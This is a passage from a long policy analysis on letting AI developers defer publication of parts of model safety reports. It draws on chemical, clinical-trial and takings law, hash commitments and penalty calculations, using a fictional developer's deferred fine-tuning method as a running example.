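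Prior approval is therefore practical for commercial deferrals, and it allows bad claims to be rejected before they keep any information from the public. But it requires expert reviewers. An HRA official can tell from a trial's description whether it involves only healthy volunteers, whereas someone reviewing a fine-tuning method has to understand what a rival could do with it. An authority without such staff would probably approve every application.

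The authority could reduce its work by making fewer checks for short deferrals than for long ones. For the standard six months, it would check that the passage describes an evaluation method, that the published outline is good enough, and that the developer has explained how a rival would benefit. For a longer deferral, of up to 12 months, it would also examine the developer's evidence that the method has lasting value. Fully automatic deferrals on the British model would be risky, because "evaluation method" is a vaguer category than "healthy volunteers" and a developer could classify awkward results as evaluation methods.

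The law should also cover late decisions. If the authority has not answered by the normal deadline, the passage could stay confidential until it does, since publishing it would make the decision pointless. The release date would still be counted from the normal deadline, so neither side would gain time from the wait. ISRCTN has a standard sentence for trials whose sponsor has requested a deferral but not yet received one, and an AI interim record could use a similar one.

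To expose excessive confidentiality claims, the authority should publish the number of applications, grants and refusals for each developer. It should also check whether developers' deferrals of test methods are related to the scores those methods produced. If a developer always published its methods after alarming scores but deferred publication after reassuring ones, readers would have reason to suspect that the reassuring tests were weak.

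### A draft application for item (b)

The fictional developer's model report is due on 1 March 2027. If the authority receives the application on 1 February and has 10 days to decide, counted as in the British rules, it must answer by 10 February. The details below are invented but follow the questions the EPA asks chemical companies about competitive harm.

| Part of the application | What the developer writes |
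|---|---|
| Passage | Section 4.2 of the model report, nine pages: the wording of the prompts, the selection of fine-tuning examples and the training settings. The passage contains no test results. |
| What readers will get on 1 March 2027 | The biological weapons score, and an outline covering whether the testers fine-tuned the model, how much data and time they used, how many attempts they made at each task, and how the previous model scored under the same method. |
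| Who could use the passage, and how | Three named competitors with similar models. They could copy the selection of examples to improve their own models' answers in biology and chemistry, which they sell to drug companies. |
| Why this harm is probable | The method raised scores on a public chemistry test by 11 points. The best published method raises them by 4. An annex contains both sets of results. |
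| Secrecy so far | Fourteen employees and one outside evaluator have the method, all under confidentiality agreements. Customers cannot work it out by using the model. |
| Earlier use | The developer has not used this method, or a substantially similar one, on any model that it has already released. |
| Consistency | Nothing in the passage contradicts the developer's public statements about the model. |
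| Period | The standard six months. |
| Release date | 1 September 2027, or the day on which anyone publishes substantially the same method, if that is earlier. |
| Security claims | A separate application covers 12 prompts that could help someone obtain dangerous answers. |
| Attachments | The full text of section 4.2, ready to publish; the proposed interim record; a statement by a named executive that the application is accurate and complete. |

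The authority can test only the entry on probable harm. It can ask the outside evaluator to confirm the 11 points and search for published methods that do better than 4. A weaker application would state only that the method is "proprietary and commercially sensitive". The authority should reject such an application without further inquiry, because any developer could write that about any passage.

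The line on earlier use lets the authority count the six months from an older model's release if it later finds that the developer tested that model in nearly the same way.

The developer attaches the full text so that the authority can check that the passage matches its description. A British sponsor cannot do this if it applies before its trial has produced results, but an AI developer will normally have finished writing the method by the time it applies.

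### A draft interim record for item (b)

The interim record takes the place of section 4.2 in the published report, and the authority keeps a copy on a public register.

| Field | Entry on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Reference | Deferral 2027-014 |
| Responsible company | The developer's legal name and a contact address. A company that takes over the model also takes over the duty to publish. |
| Document | Model report of 1 March 2027, section 4.2 |
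| What is missing | Nine pages on how the testers prompted and fine-tuned the model before the biological weapons test |
| What readers can use meanwhile | The score in section 4.1 and the outline of the method in section 4.3 |
| Reason | Competitors could use the method to improve their own models' scientific abilities. |
| Decision | The authority approved the deferral on 10 February 2027 after reading the full text. |
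| Release date | 1 September 2027 |
| Earlier release | The developer must publish sooner if anyone else publishes substantially the same method. |
| Extensions | None |
| Other gaps | The developer is also withholding 12 prompts on security grounds. They will not appear on the release date. |
| Changes to this record | None |

The reason is more specific than any of the British standard sentences, but it omits the 11-point improvement, which would show competitors how much the method is worth. Without the entry on other gaps, readers in September might mistake the published section for the complete method.

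Both the developer and the authority should check the wording before it appears. ISRCTN warns sponsors that all entries in its registry are permanent, so sponsors must keep commercially sensitive details out of the first version. An AI register also needs permanent entries, because if a developer could overwrite the release date, nobody could later tell that it had changed.

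## What happens when the deferral period ends

When a deferral period ends, the firm publishes the information, obtains an extension or goes to court. In the United States, thousands of chemical confidentiality claims are now reaching this point. Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in June 2016 so that most claims last ten years, and the first expired on 22 June 2026.

### How a chemical confidentiality claim expires

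Section 14(e) of the act sets deadlines for both the company and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. At least 60 days before a claim expires, the EPA notifies the company. It posts a public list of filings with expiring claims, and it may also write to the company through its electronic filing system.
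2. At least 30 days before the claim expires, a company that wants to keep the information secret requests an extension and explains why it still needs one.
3. The EPA reviews the request and either grants or refuses it.
4. If the EPA grants the request, the extension lasts up to ten more years.

The EPA has 30 days to decide on an extension request, according to its presentation for companies, *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests*. Its staff must review every extension request, but for many new claims they can check a representative 25%. The law firm Steptoe explains that if the EPA rejects a claim and intends to disclose the information, it must warn the company at least 30 days in advance. The company can use that time to submit more evidence or to sue.

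The EPA reviews every request, but it may have to rely on old evidence. Unless the secret is a chemical's identity, a company can ask the EPA to review the reasons in the company's original filing again. If it does, the online form gives it no way to update them. Reasons from 2016 show little about what a competitor could do with the information in 2026.

Evidence about an AI method would go out of date much faster. The fictional developer's February 2027 application relied on evidence that its method raised scores on a chemistry test by 11 points, compared with 4 for the best published method. By August, somebody may have published a method that raises them by 10, so the authority should require a new comparison with every extension request.

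For chemical identities, the EPA also prevents companies from restarting the ten-year confidentiality period with later filings about the same substance. The period runs from the first claim the agency approved for that substance, so a company that files in the eighth year may get only two years of secrecy. An AI authority could do the same by counting a deferral from the first model tested with a given method. The EPA's public inventory of chemicals shows that this is workable, since it lists a single expiry date for each confidential substance.

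### What happens when someone misses a deadline

If a company does not request an extension in time, its claim expires without further notice. This can happen by accident, because the employee who made the filing may have left years ago. According to Steptoe, companies worry about staff changes, the notification process and the work of tracking old claims. The EPA partly allows for this by letting an official who was not involved in the original filing request the extension, and by including a field on the form for companies that have changed their name.

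If the EPA misses a deadline, the information stays secret, because the agency will not release anything until it has given the required notice and finished any review. Even a weak request from a company therefore keeps the information secret for a year if it goes unread for that long.

It makes sense to treat the two sides differently because the EPA can correct a late publication by publishing, but it cannot make information secret again. A few more months of secrecy also make little difference for a ten-year-old chemical filing. But if an AI authority took three months too long to review a six-month deferral, it would lengthen the secrecy by half, and people might have stopped using the model before they could read about its tests.

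Late reviews are a realistic risk. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the EPA regularly takes longer than the 90 days the law allows to review new chemicals. On 1 June 2026 it had 571 submissions waiting, down from 584 in January. These figures cover new-chemical reviews, so they don't show how quickly the agency handles requests to extend confidentiality. But the agency has asked to cut the equivalent of about 61 full-time staff from its work under the act, and its power to charge companies fees was due to end on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

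An AI law could protect developers from a mistaken publication without letting a slow authority keep information secret indefinitely. The last column of the table lists proposed rules for this.

| Missed deadline | Chemical information under TSCA | Proposed rule for an AI deferral |
|---|---|---|
| The firm does not request an extension in time | Protection lapses, and the EPA may publish without further notice | The text becomes public on the release date |
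| The regulator does not notify the firm | The information stays secret until the regulator does so | The release date stands, because the interim record already states it |
| The regulator does not decide on a timely request | The information stays secret until the regulator decides | The text stays secret for up to 30 more days and then becomes public |

Under the last rule, a developer with a good case could lose its secret because the authority was slow. That would be unfair, but the developer would already have had the full period the authority originally promised. It could also ask a court to order a decision during the 30 days.

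### Why expired information may remain unpublished

Once a claim has expired, the EPA is "not required to safeguard" the information, which "may be made public". These rules do not require the agency to publish it, however, so an expired filing could sit unread in the agency's records for years. As with health and safety studies under section 14(b), the public may see it only if somebody knows what to request.

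The EPA (2026) released its first list of expiring confidentiality claims on 24 April 2026, covering those due to expire between 22 June and 31 July, and promised monthly updates. That was 59 days before the first claims expired, one day short of the required notice, although the EPA may have written to those companies earlier. Anderson (2026), in *EPA Publishes List TSCA CBI Claims Approaching Expiration*, counted 294 entries, each with a case number, an expiry date and the type of filing. The lists should help researchers, who could use a case number to request the file. The first list left out claims for chemical identities, whose expiry dates appear in the TSCA inventory.

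The EPA expects several thousand filings to reach their expiry date by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe. There appears to be no public count yet of how many claims have lapsed, how many extensions the EPA has granted or how much expired information it has published. The lists show only which claims are about to expire. Even a high rate of expiry would be hard to interpret, since a company may let a claim lapse because it has stopped selling the product.

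An AI authority can publish deferred information without waiting for the public to request it. The fictional developer attached the full text of its method to its application, so the authority can publish it on the release date if the developer does nothing. The authority would first remove the 12 prompts that the developer is withholding on security grounds. The public register should then link to the text and give its publication date, so anyone can count how many deferrals ended in publication.

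### The timetable for the fictional developer

The developer must publish item (b), its prompting and fine-tuning method, by 1 September 2027. The chemical deadlines would give the following timetable.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2027 | Last day for the authority to notify the developer |
| 2 August 2027 | Last day for the developer to request an extension |
| 1 September 2027 | Release date, and the last day for the authority to decide on a request made on 2 August |
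| 1 October 2027 | Earliest publication if the authority refuses on 1 September and must then give 30 days' warning |

The last row gives developers a reason to make requests they expect to be refused. A developer could apply on 2 August, be refused on 1 September and still keep its method secret until October. Under the earlier assumptions about the value of secrecy, that extra month is worth about $650,000, and the request would probably cost far less.

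The authority could remove this incentive by taking the first three steps 30 days earlier. It would notify the developer by 3 June, receive any request by 3 July and decide by 2 August, so that the 30-day warning ended on the release date. However, the developer would have to show in early July what its rivals will still be unable to do in September. This seems acceptable because two months is a short time to look ahead.

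An extension for item (b) could run until 1 March 2028 at the latest, since 12 months is a reasonable maximum for evaluation methods. To get the extension, the developer would have to show that its method was still clearly better than any published one. If the best published method now added 10 points on the chemistry test and the developer's added 11, the authority should refuse.

This timetable does not work for item (d), the exact training compute, which the developer must publish after three months, by 1 June 2027. Under the chemical deadlines, the authority would notify the developer by 2 April, about a month after the deferral began. With the extra 30 days, it would do so by 3 March, two days after the deferral began. Deferrals this short should have no extensions. The developer knows the release date from the start, and the authority can consider any special circumstances when it first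 sets the period.

### Lawsuits can delay release without succeeding

A company that cannot get an extension may ask a court to stop publication. The best recent example from chemical law is *Arkema v. EPA*, although it concerns claims that have not expired. In an older lawsuit, environmental groups accuse the EPA of unlawfully withholding health and safety information about new chemicals. The court ordered the agency to give the groups about 84 unredacted premanufacture notices, which companies file before making a new chemical, by 23 March 2026. The groups would receive the notices under a protective order limiting what they can do with them, so the notices would not become public.

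Arkema, a chemical manufacturer, had filed some of these notices. Bloomberg Law's *Arkema Asks Court to Bar EPA From Releasing Its Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the company asked for an injunction after receiving two notices from the EPA in February. Arkema argues that the disclosure is too broad, that the protective order is too weak and that TSCA does not authorise the EPA to hand over the documents.

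The EPA missed the March deadline and asked the court to suspend the order because of Arkema's lawsuit. The court then gave the agency until 22 May so that the parties could try to resolve the company's concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026). By late June the deadline had moved to 24 July, and Beveridge & Diamond expected the court to extend it again.

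Arkema delayed disclosure by at least four months without winning its case. A similar delay would keep the fictional developer's method secret for ten months instead of six. The developer might gain from suing even if it expected to lose, because the secret would lose most of its remaining value during the lawsuit anyway.

To reduce this risk, an AI law could require a developer to challenge the release date within 30 days of the decision that sets it. The authority approves the deferral for item (b) on 10 February 2027, so a court would have more than five months to rule between the end of the 30 days and the release date. A later lawsuit could concern only new facts, such as a refused extension. A court might still hear a late constitutional claim, but the developer would have to explain why it had waited.

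### When publishing a trade secret counts as taking property

An AI developer would probably also argue that publication takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that American courts use two tests. Under the "total wipeout" rule, a regulation takes property if it removes all economically beneficial use of it. If some value remains, a court applies the *Penn Central* test, which considers three things:

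- how much the regulation reduces the property's value;
- whether it interferes with reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment;
- the character of the government's action, for instance whether it resembles the seizure of land for a road.

The second consideration decided the pesticide case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA data over many years, during which Congress changed the rules on secrecy, so the Supreme Court divided the data by submission date. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it. From then until the end of September 1978, the law let companies mark their trade secrets and forbade the EPA to disclose them, so the government could owe compensation for using or disclosing these data. After that, companies knew from an amended law how the EPA would use and disclose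 their data, so a company that still chose to submit them was not owed compensation.

The amended pesticide law also gave companies time-limited rights over their data. A company that registered a new active ingredient got ten years of exclusive use of its data. Competitors could rely on most other data during the first 15 years only if they offered to pay. After that, the EPA could use the data freely when it assessed a competitor's product. These periods control who may benefit from the data, not who may read them, so they are not deferrals. They do show that Congress can limit a commercial advantage to a fixed number of years.

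In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their products' ingredients. Musser describes it as the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One applied the total wipeout rule, because a trade secret ceases to exist once the public knows it. The other thought this rule should cover only land, but found the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

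### How a release date weakens the developer's claim

A developer that receives a deferral knows from the start that secrecy will end. The fictional developer applied for a period that ends on 1 September 2027, and the public register has shown this date since March. It could not reasonably have invested in its method expecting the government to keep the method secret in 2028. Its position is close to Monsanto's after 1978, when the company knew the rules before it handed over its data.

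A more recent case, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (9th Cir. 2025), supports this argument. Oregon requires drug companies to report information about their prices and may later publish some of it. The court rejected the industry's claim that the law takes trade secrets. Judge Bea, who disagreed with his colleagues on another question, agreed on this one. Oregon's trade secret law had long contained an exception for the public interest, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection. A specific disclosure date should weaken an expectation of secrecy more than a general exception does.

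The case has limits as a precedent. The companies challenged the whole law before the state had published any secret, and a company could still sue over an actual publication. The industry has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and Oregon opposed that request in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois.

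Musser draws a similar lesson from *Monsanto*. When a company must give information to the government to obtain a benefit such as a licence, the government can refuse to promise that the information will stay secret. The letter approving a deferral should state that confidentiality ends on the release date and that the developer has no right to an extension. Each extension should repeat this, so that the developer cannot later present a series of approvals as a promise of continued confidentiality.

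The first of two main objections comes from scholars who argue that the government may not make companies give up their property rights in exchange for a licence. They argue that announcing an unconstitutional demand in advance does not make it constitutional. This objection is about the duty to publish. If a legislature may not require a developer to publish its test method at all, delaying publication by six months does not solve the problem. If it may require publication, the deferral only makes the duty less burdensome.

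The second objection is that expectations do not matter under the total wipeout rule. Publishing item (b) on any date would destroy it as a trade secret. Much then depends on how a court measures the loss. Under the earlier assumptions, the secret is worth $11.5 million in total, and a six-month deferral protects $7.5 million of that. A court that considered the secret's whole life would find a loss of about $4 million, or 35%. A court that considered only its value on 1 September 2027 would find a total loss. *Philip Morris* does not settle the question, because only one of the two judges in the majority applied the total wipeout rule to trade secrets.

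A release date also gives the state no defense against a claim under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Judge Bea would have struck down part of the Oregon law on that ground, and a developer could make the same argument no matter how long the state had let it delay disclosure.

### When the law changes after the work is done

The argument from expectations is weaker if a developer created its secret before anyone announced a duty to publish. xAI's lawsuit against California over AB 2013, the state's law on training data, raises this problem. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 but applies to AI systems released since the start of 2022. xAI argues that it learned of the rules only after a full year in business and that American law has long protected trade secrets.

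California can answer that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state that companies are free to accept or decline. Hattingh thinks this answer is much weaker for systems already on the market, because their developers cannot go back and decline. But he doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy. California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and no state had a tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data. AI regulation was so new when xAI started that the company had no reason to assume the rules would stay the same.

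The courts may never have to decide who is right about this. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" on 12 topics, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the provision that lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges. xAI would first have to show that such a summary reveals a trade secret, and the trial judge found in March 2026 that it had not done so. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the judge left open whether xAI could still prove this with better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would reveal secrets.

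The judge also found that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers decide which model to use, so he applied a less demanding test. The same reasoning might apply to a model report, since customers also use safety information to choose between models. It applies less easily to a description of a fine-tuning method, which few customers would read.

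*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision on the appeal by 28 November 2026, ten days after the hearing. The appeal concerns only whether the court should suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, but the panel also cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug pricing and climate change. The trial court has paused its proceedings, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

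For a new deferral law, the strength of a developer's claim would depend on when it did the work:

- If it created the method after the law passed, it knew about the duty and has a weak claim.
- If it created the method earlier but used it on a model released after the law took effect, its claim is somewhat stronger. It could still have tested the new model in another way and kept the old method secret.
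- If it released the model before the law passed, it has the strongest claim, because it can no longer avoid the duty.

The redaction clauses in current state laws make the third case harder for the government. A developer that relied on them in 2026 could compare itself to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. The comparison is imperfect, because these states do not hold the redacted text and never promised to leave the law unchanged. But the tobacco companies won without an explicit promise, and the AI developers would have a written one covering at least the period before the law changed.

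A legislature can avoid most of this risk by applying the new duty only to models released after the law takes effect. The law should also state that permission to redact under the old rules gives no right to secrecy in later reports. Limiting the duty to new models would keep the test methods for older models secret, which is a real loss if people still use those models. If the legislature wants those methods too, it could give developers a full deferral period from the day the law takes effect, which would reduce the surprise but not remove it.

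Another option is to offer compensation. According to Musser, the court struck down the whole Massachusetts law because it gave tobacco companies no way to claim payment. The pesticide law survived partly because it sent disputes about the value of data to an arbitrator first, with the courts as a last resort. Under a similar system, an AI developer that objected to publication would have to prove what its secret was still worth. Under the earlier assumptions, item (b) would still be worth about $4 million. A court would also have less reason to stop publication if the developer could be paid instead.

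The government might not have to pay even if a court found that publication reduced the value of a secret. Musser points out that courts have allowed uncompensated takings in emergencies and have given states more freedom when they regulate to protect public health. He thinks a duty to share safety testing procedures could arguably fall under an extension of these principles, but no court has decided whether it does.

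## Detecting and penalising late publication

A deferral serves the public only if the firm publishes the information when the deferral ends. Clinical trials provide the best available evidence on whether firms meet legal publication deadlines, and sponsors in the United States and the European Union often miss them. Anyone can see on a public register that results are missing, but regulators have hardly ever punished a sponsor for failing to publish on time.

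### The American rule on trial results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors to publish the results of most drug and device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) sets out the detailed rules (42 CFR Part 11). According to the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register, results are normally due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. The requirement does not cover phase 1 drug trials, which account for most of British sponsors' deferral requests.

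A sponsor can postpone its results by submitting a certificate before the normal deadline, in either of two situations:

- The product had no approval for any use when the trial reached primary completion, and the sponsor intends to go on developing it and is seeking approval or may seek it later.
- The product already has approval, and its manufacturer has applied for approval of a new use or will do so within a year.

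The results are then due 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the product for the use studied in the trial, or 30 days after the application fails in certain ways, such as when the sponsor withdraws it and does not resubmit it for 210 days. If neither deadline has arrived two years after the sponsor submitted the certificate, the confidentiality deferral ends and the results are due then.

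An American certificate is easier to obtain than a British deferral. The sponsor does not have to say how publication would harm it, and no one has to approve the delay. Almost any company with an unapproved drug can truthfully state that it "may" seek approval one day.

The sponsor also chooses when the two years start, because they run from the date it submits its certificate. Suppose a trial reaches primary completion on 1 June 2027, so its results are due by 1 June 2028. A sponsor that submits its certificate on 1 June 2027 must publish by 1 June 2029. If it waits until 31 May 2028, it has until 31 May 2030. An AI law can avoid this by counting the deferral from the normal publication deadline.

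The two-year limit can be extended, a weakness the chemical rules share. A sponsor can request an extension for "good cause", more than once for the same trial, but must explain the delay and estimate when it will publish. If the register's officials refuse, the sponsor still has at least 30 days from the refusal to publish, and if it appeals and loses, at least another 30 from that decision.

### Many missing results and no fines

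The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for missing trial results. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reports that when the agency checked compliance in 2026, 29.6% of the studies that the law probably covered had no results on the register. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Some of these trials had results that had not yet passed the register's quality review.

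The mildest step is a reminder. The FDA can then send a "pre-notice", which asks the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily, and after that a formal notice of noncompliance. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. None had led to a civil penalty by April 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, which the agency sent to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October.

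The few sponsors that received a formal notice tended to respond. Acceleron Pharma had published a trial's results in a paywalled journal in 2019, but put them on the register only after the FDA threatened it with fines in 2021. Ocugen, whose dry eye drug had failed its main test, submitted its results within the notice's 30-day deadline.

However, those 30 days weaken the deterrent. According to FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, a sponsor may be fined if it does not correct the violation within 30 days of the notice. A sponsor can therefore miss its deadline by years and publish only if a notice arrives, at little risk. Anthropic's proposed right to cure would create the same incentive for AI developers. A cure period makes sense for an honest mistake in a document, but a developer that has known its release date for six months does not need one.

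The FDA has declined to commit to more fines. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the agency for more notices, fines where appropriate and a public list of pre-notices. FDA (2024) granted the petition in part, agreeing to publish the pre-notices but citing its discretion in refusing the request for penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Gottfried (2026), in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, lists other sanctions available to the agency, including criminal and civil action and the withholding of government grants.

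Withholding money may work better than threatening a fine that nobody expects to pay. In February 2020 the British Medical Research Council began to suspend funding for trials that broke its registration rules. According to the council, 98% of trials fully complied afterwards, up from 56% before. Other factors may have contributed to the increase, and registering a trial is much easier than publishing disappointing results, but the change is large.

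### The 2026 study of the European register

A European law that took effect in 2022 requires sponsors to publish a scientific summary and a lay summary of trial results on a new register, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), normally within 12 months of a trial's end. Till Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes the first study of whether sponsors comply. Bruckner, a researcher at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, led the team. It examined the first 234 trials in phases 2 to 4 whose results were due, as they stood in November 2025. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

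A letter from Health Action International (2026) and other health groups breaks down the failures.

| What the sponsor had published | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full results on time | 116 | 49.6% |
| Full results, but late | 20 | 8.5% |
| Full scientific results, but no lay summary | 4 | 1.7% |
| A scientific document without participant numbers, data on every main outcome, or both | 47 | 20.1% |
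| No scientific document | 47 | 20.1% |

The last three rows cover the 98 trials that the study counts as not fully reported. For 94 of them, readers had no adequate scientific results.

The 47 deficient documents matter most for the design of a deferral. In some, the sponsor stated that it had not yet analysed the results, or never had. Others had key outcomes redacted, and a few did not make clear whether the trial had recruited anyone. Bruckner concludes that sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators did not check the files. A count of uploads would have recorded all 47 as published. Such documents are harder to submit to the American register, because it requires specific data in tables, such as how many people started and finished each arm of the trial, and reviews submissions.

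The proportion of trials with missing results varied between national regulators, each of which supervises some of the trials. Results were missing for 9 of 30 trials supervised by a German regulator (BUKO Pharma-Kampagne, 2026) and 17 of 25 supervised by the French one (Formindep, 2026). These numbers are too small to rank the regulators, and the trials' sponsors may also differ between them.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the register, responded quickly. In *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network*, dated 2 July 2026, the EMA and its partners reported that the system now emails sponsors directly and lets regulators track missing results by country. They promised to publish the number of trials with results by the end of 2026, but announced no fines and no systematic check of what the documents contain.

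Reminders alone can improve reporting a fair amount. On the EU's older clinical trial register, Austria's reporting rate rose from 26% to 65% in less than two years after its regulator became involved, according to TranspariMED (2022). Countries whose regulators did little made less progress. Regulators rarely imposed fines. RAPS reported that in 2022 most countries with a maximum fine had set it between €25,000 and €50,000, which a drug company would hardly notice, though Belgium allowed €250,000.

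### What missed deadlines imply for deferrals

The American and European figures measure compliance with ordinary deadlines, not how many firms publish when a deferral expires. The FDA's 29.6% does not separate sponsors that had filed a delay certificate from those that had not. The EU has abolished the deferrals it once allowed for trials.

Firms with deferrals could comply better than trial sponsors do. The firm has applied for a particular release date, a regulator knows that date, and the text may already exist. Many late trial sponsors are universities or small companies that have run out of staff or money, while a frontier developer has plenty of both. But compliance could also be worse. Every firm with a deferral has claimed that publication would harm it, whereas many trial sponsors fail to publish only through neglect. By the release date, the product may also be old and few people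 may be waiting for the text.

A deadline in law, a public register and a power to fine are not enough to ensure publication on time. The United States had all three, and nearly a third of results were still missing. An AI authority also has to open each document on the release date and compare it with what the developer promised. With perhaps 60 deferrals a year, it could check them all.

### Making lateness visible

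The public register of interim records should mark each deferral as pending, published, late or extended, and show how many days overdue each late entry is. The EMA's promised quarterly figures will be totals, so readers will not be able to tell from them which companies are late.

Outsiders can build such a list if the register's data are good enough. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which tracks American trials because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The site ranks sponsors, counts the days each trial is overdue and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. A similar site for the older EU register also names sponsors.

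A tracker of late publication depends on accurate register entries. The 2018 cohort study *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* found that half of all trials due to report had not complied. Errors, gaps and contradictions in the entries for some other trials made it impossible to tell whether they had complied. Only the authority should therefore be able to change a deferral's status in an AI register.

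Neither a list nor a tracker can reveal a passage the developer never declared, or a published method that differs from the one the testers used. Someone inside the company usually has to report either problem. In the fictional developer's case, fourteen employees and one outside evaluator know the method in item (b), so fifteen people could notice a false version.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The fictional developer's testers would probably qualify. The outside evaluator is not an employee, so a deferral law should protect evaluators explicitly. It should also state that a confidentiality agreement does not prevent anyone from reporting a false or missing text to the authority.

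### Depositing the text and publishing its hash

The full text attached to the application serves as a deposit, which the authority can publish on the release date. A deposit would have prevented most of the failures in the European study only if someone had checked the documents on arrival, because releasing a worthless document on time does not make it useful.

Storing several developers' deposited methods together also makes them attractive to thieves. The authority could keep the files on computers without an internet connection, or encrypt them and have a separate body keep the key. Very dangerous material, such as the fictional developer's 12 withheld prompts, needs stricter protection than a method with only commercial value.

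The public cannot read the deposit, so it has to trust that nobody changes the text before publication. A cryptographic hash removes most of the need for this trust. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to construct a different file with the same code.

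For item (b), the procedure would run as follows:

1. On 1 March 2027 the developer publishes the hash of section 4.2 in the interim record and deposits the file with the authority.
2. The authority computes the hash of its copy and confirms that the two match.
3. On 1 September 2027 the authority publishes the file.
4. Any reader computes the hash and compares it with the one from March. If they match, the text has not changed.

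A plain hash would not hide item (d), the training compute. The public already knows that the figure is between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. If the developer states it to three significant digits, there are only about 700 possibilities, and a rival could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals that number on the release date. This takes almost no effort, so the law could require it for every deferred passage.

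The authority has to decide exactly which file to hash. If a developer hashes a whole section and the authority removes dangerous prompts from it before publication, the hashes will not match even though nobody cheated. The developer should put those prompts in a separate file with its own hash. Saving a document again in another program can also change its hash, so the authority must publish the same file that it received.

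A matching hash proves that the published file is the one the developer committed to in March, but not that the file was true or complete then, or that the testers used the method it describes. The hash also cannot make anyone publish. If the hashes differ, readers learn that something changed but not what, unless the authority has kept the original. The deposit and the hash are therefore worth using together.

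### Maximum penalties in the AI laws

No current AI law sets a release date for deferred information, so none has a penalty for missing one. Their penalties for failing to publish other required documents give an idea of what a legislature might choose.

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

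The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. But the fine is for breaching the act, not the voluntary Code of Practice, so a company that published a summary late would not necessarily owe anything.

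### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose the fictional developer considers keeping item (b) secret after 1 September 2027. Under the earlier assumptions, the secret is worth $11.5 million in total and its monthly value halves every four months. The part that remains after six months is

11.5 × (½)^(6/4) ≈ $4.1 million.

If the developer cares only about money, it will publish on time when the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $4.1 million. If that chance is 25%, the penalty must exceed $4.1 million ÷ 0.25, or about $16 million. The table shows how this minimum changes with the chance of paying and with how quickly the secret loses value.

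| Chance of paying | Value halves every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.7 million | $4.1 million | $11 million |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $8.2 million | $22 million |
| 25% | $2.9 million | $16 million | $45 million |
| 5% | $14 million | $82 million | $223 million |

If a court treated the late document as a single violation, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be enough only in the top left cell. Under the four-month assumption, even a developer that was certain to pay it would profit from publishing late. If the developer also owed New York's $3 million for a repeated violation, the total of $4 million would still be slightly less than its gain from the delay. The European maximum would be enough in most cells for any large developer.

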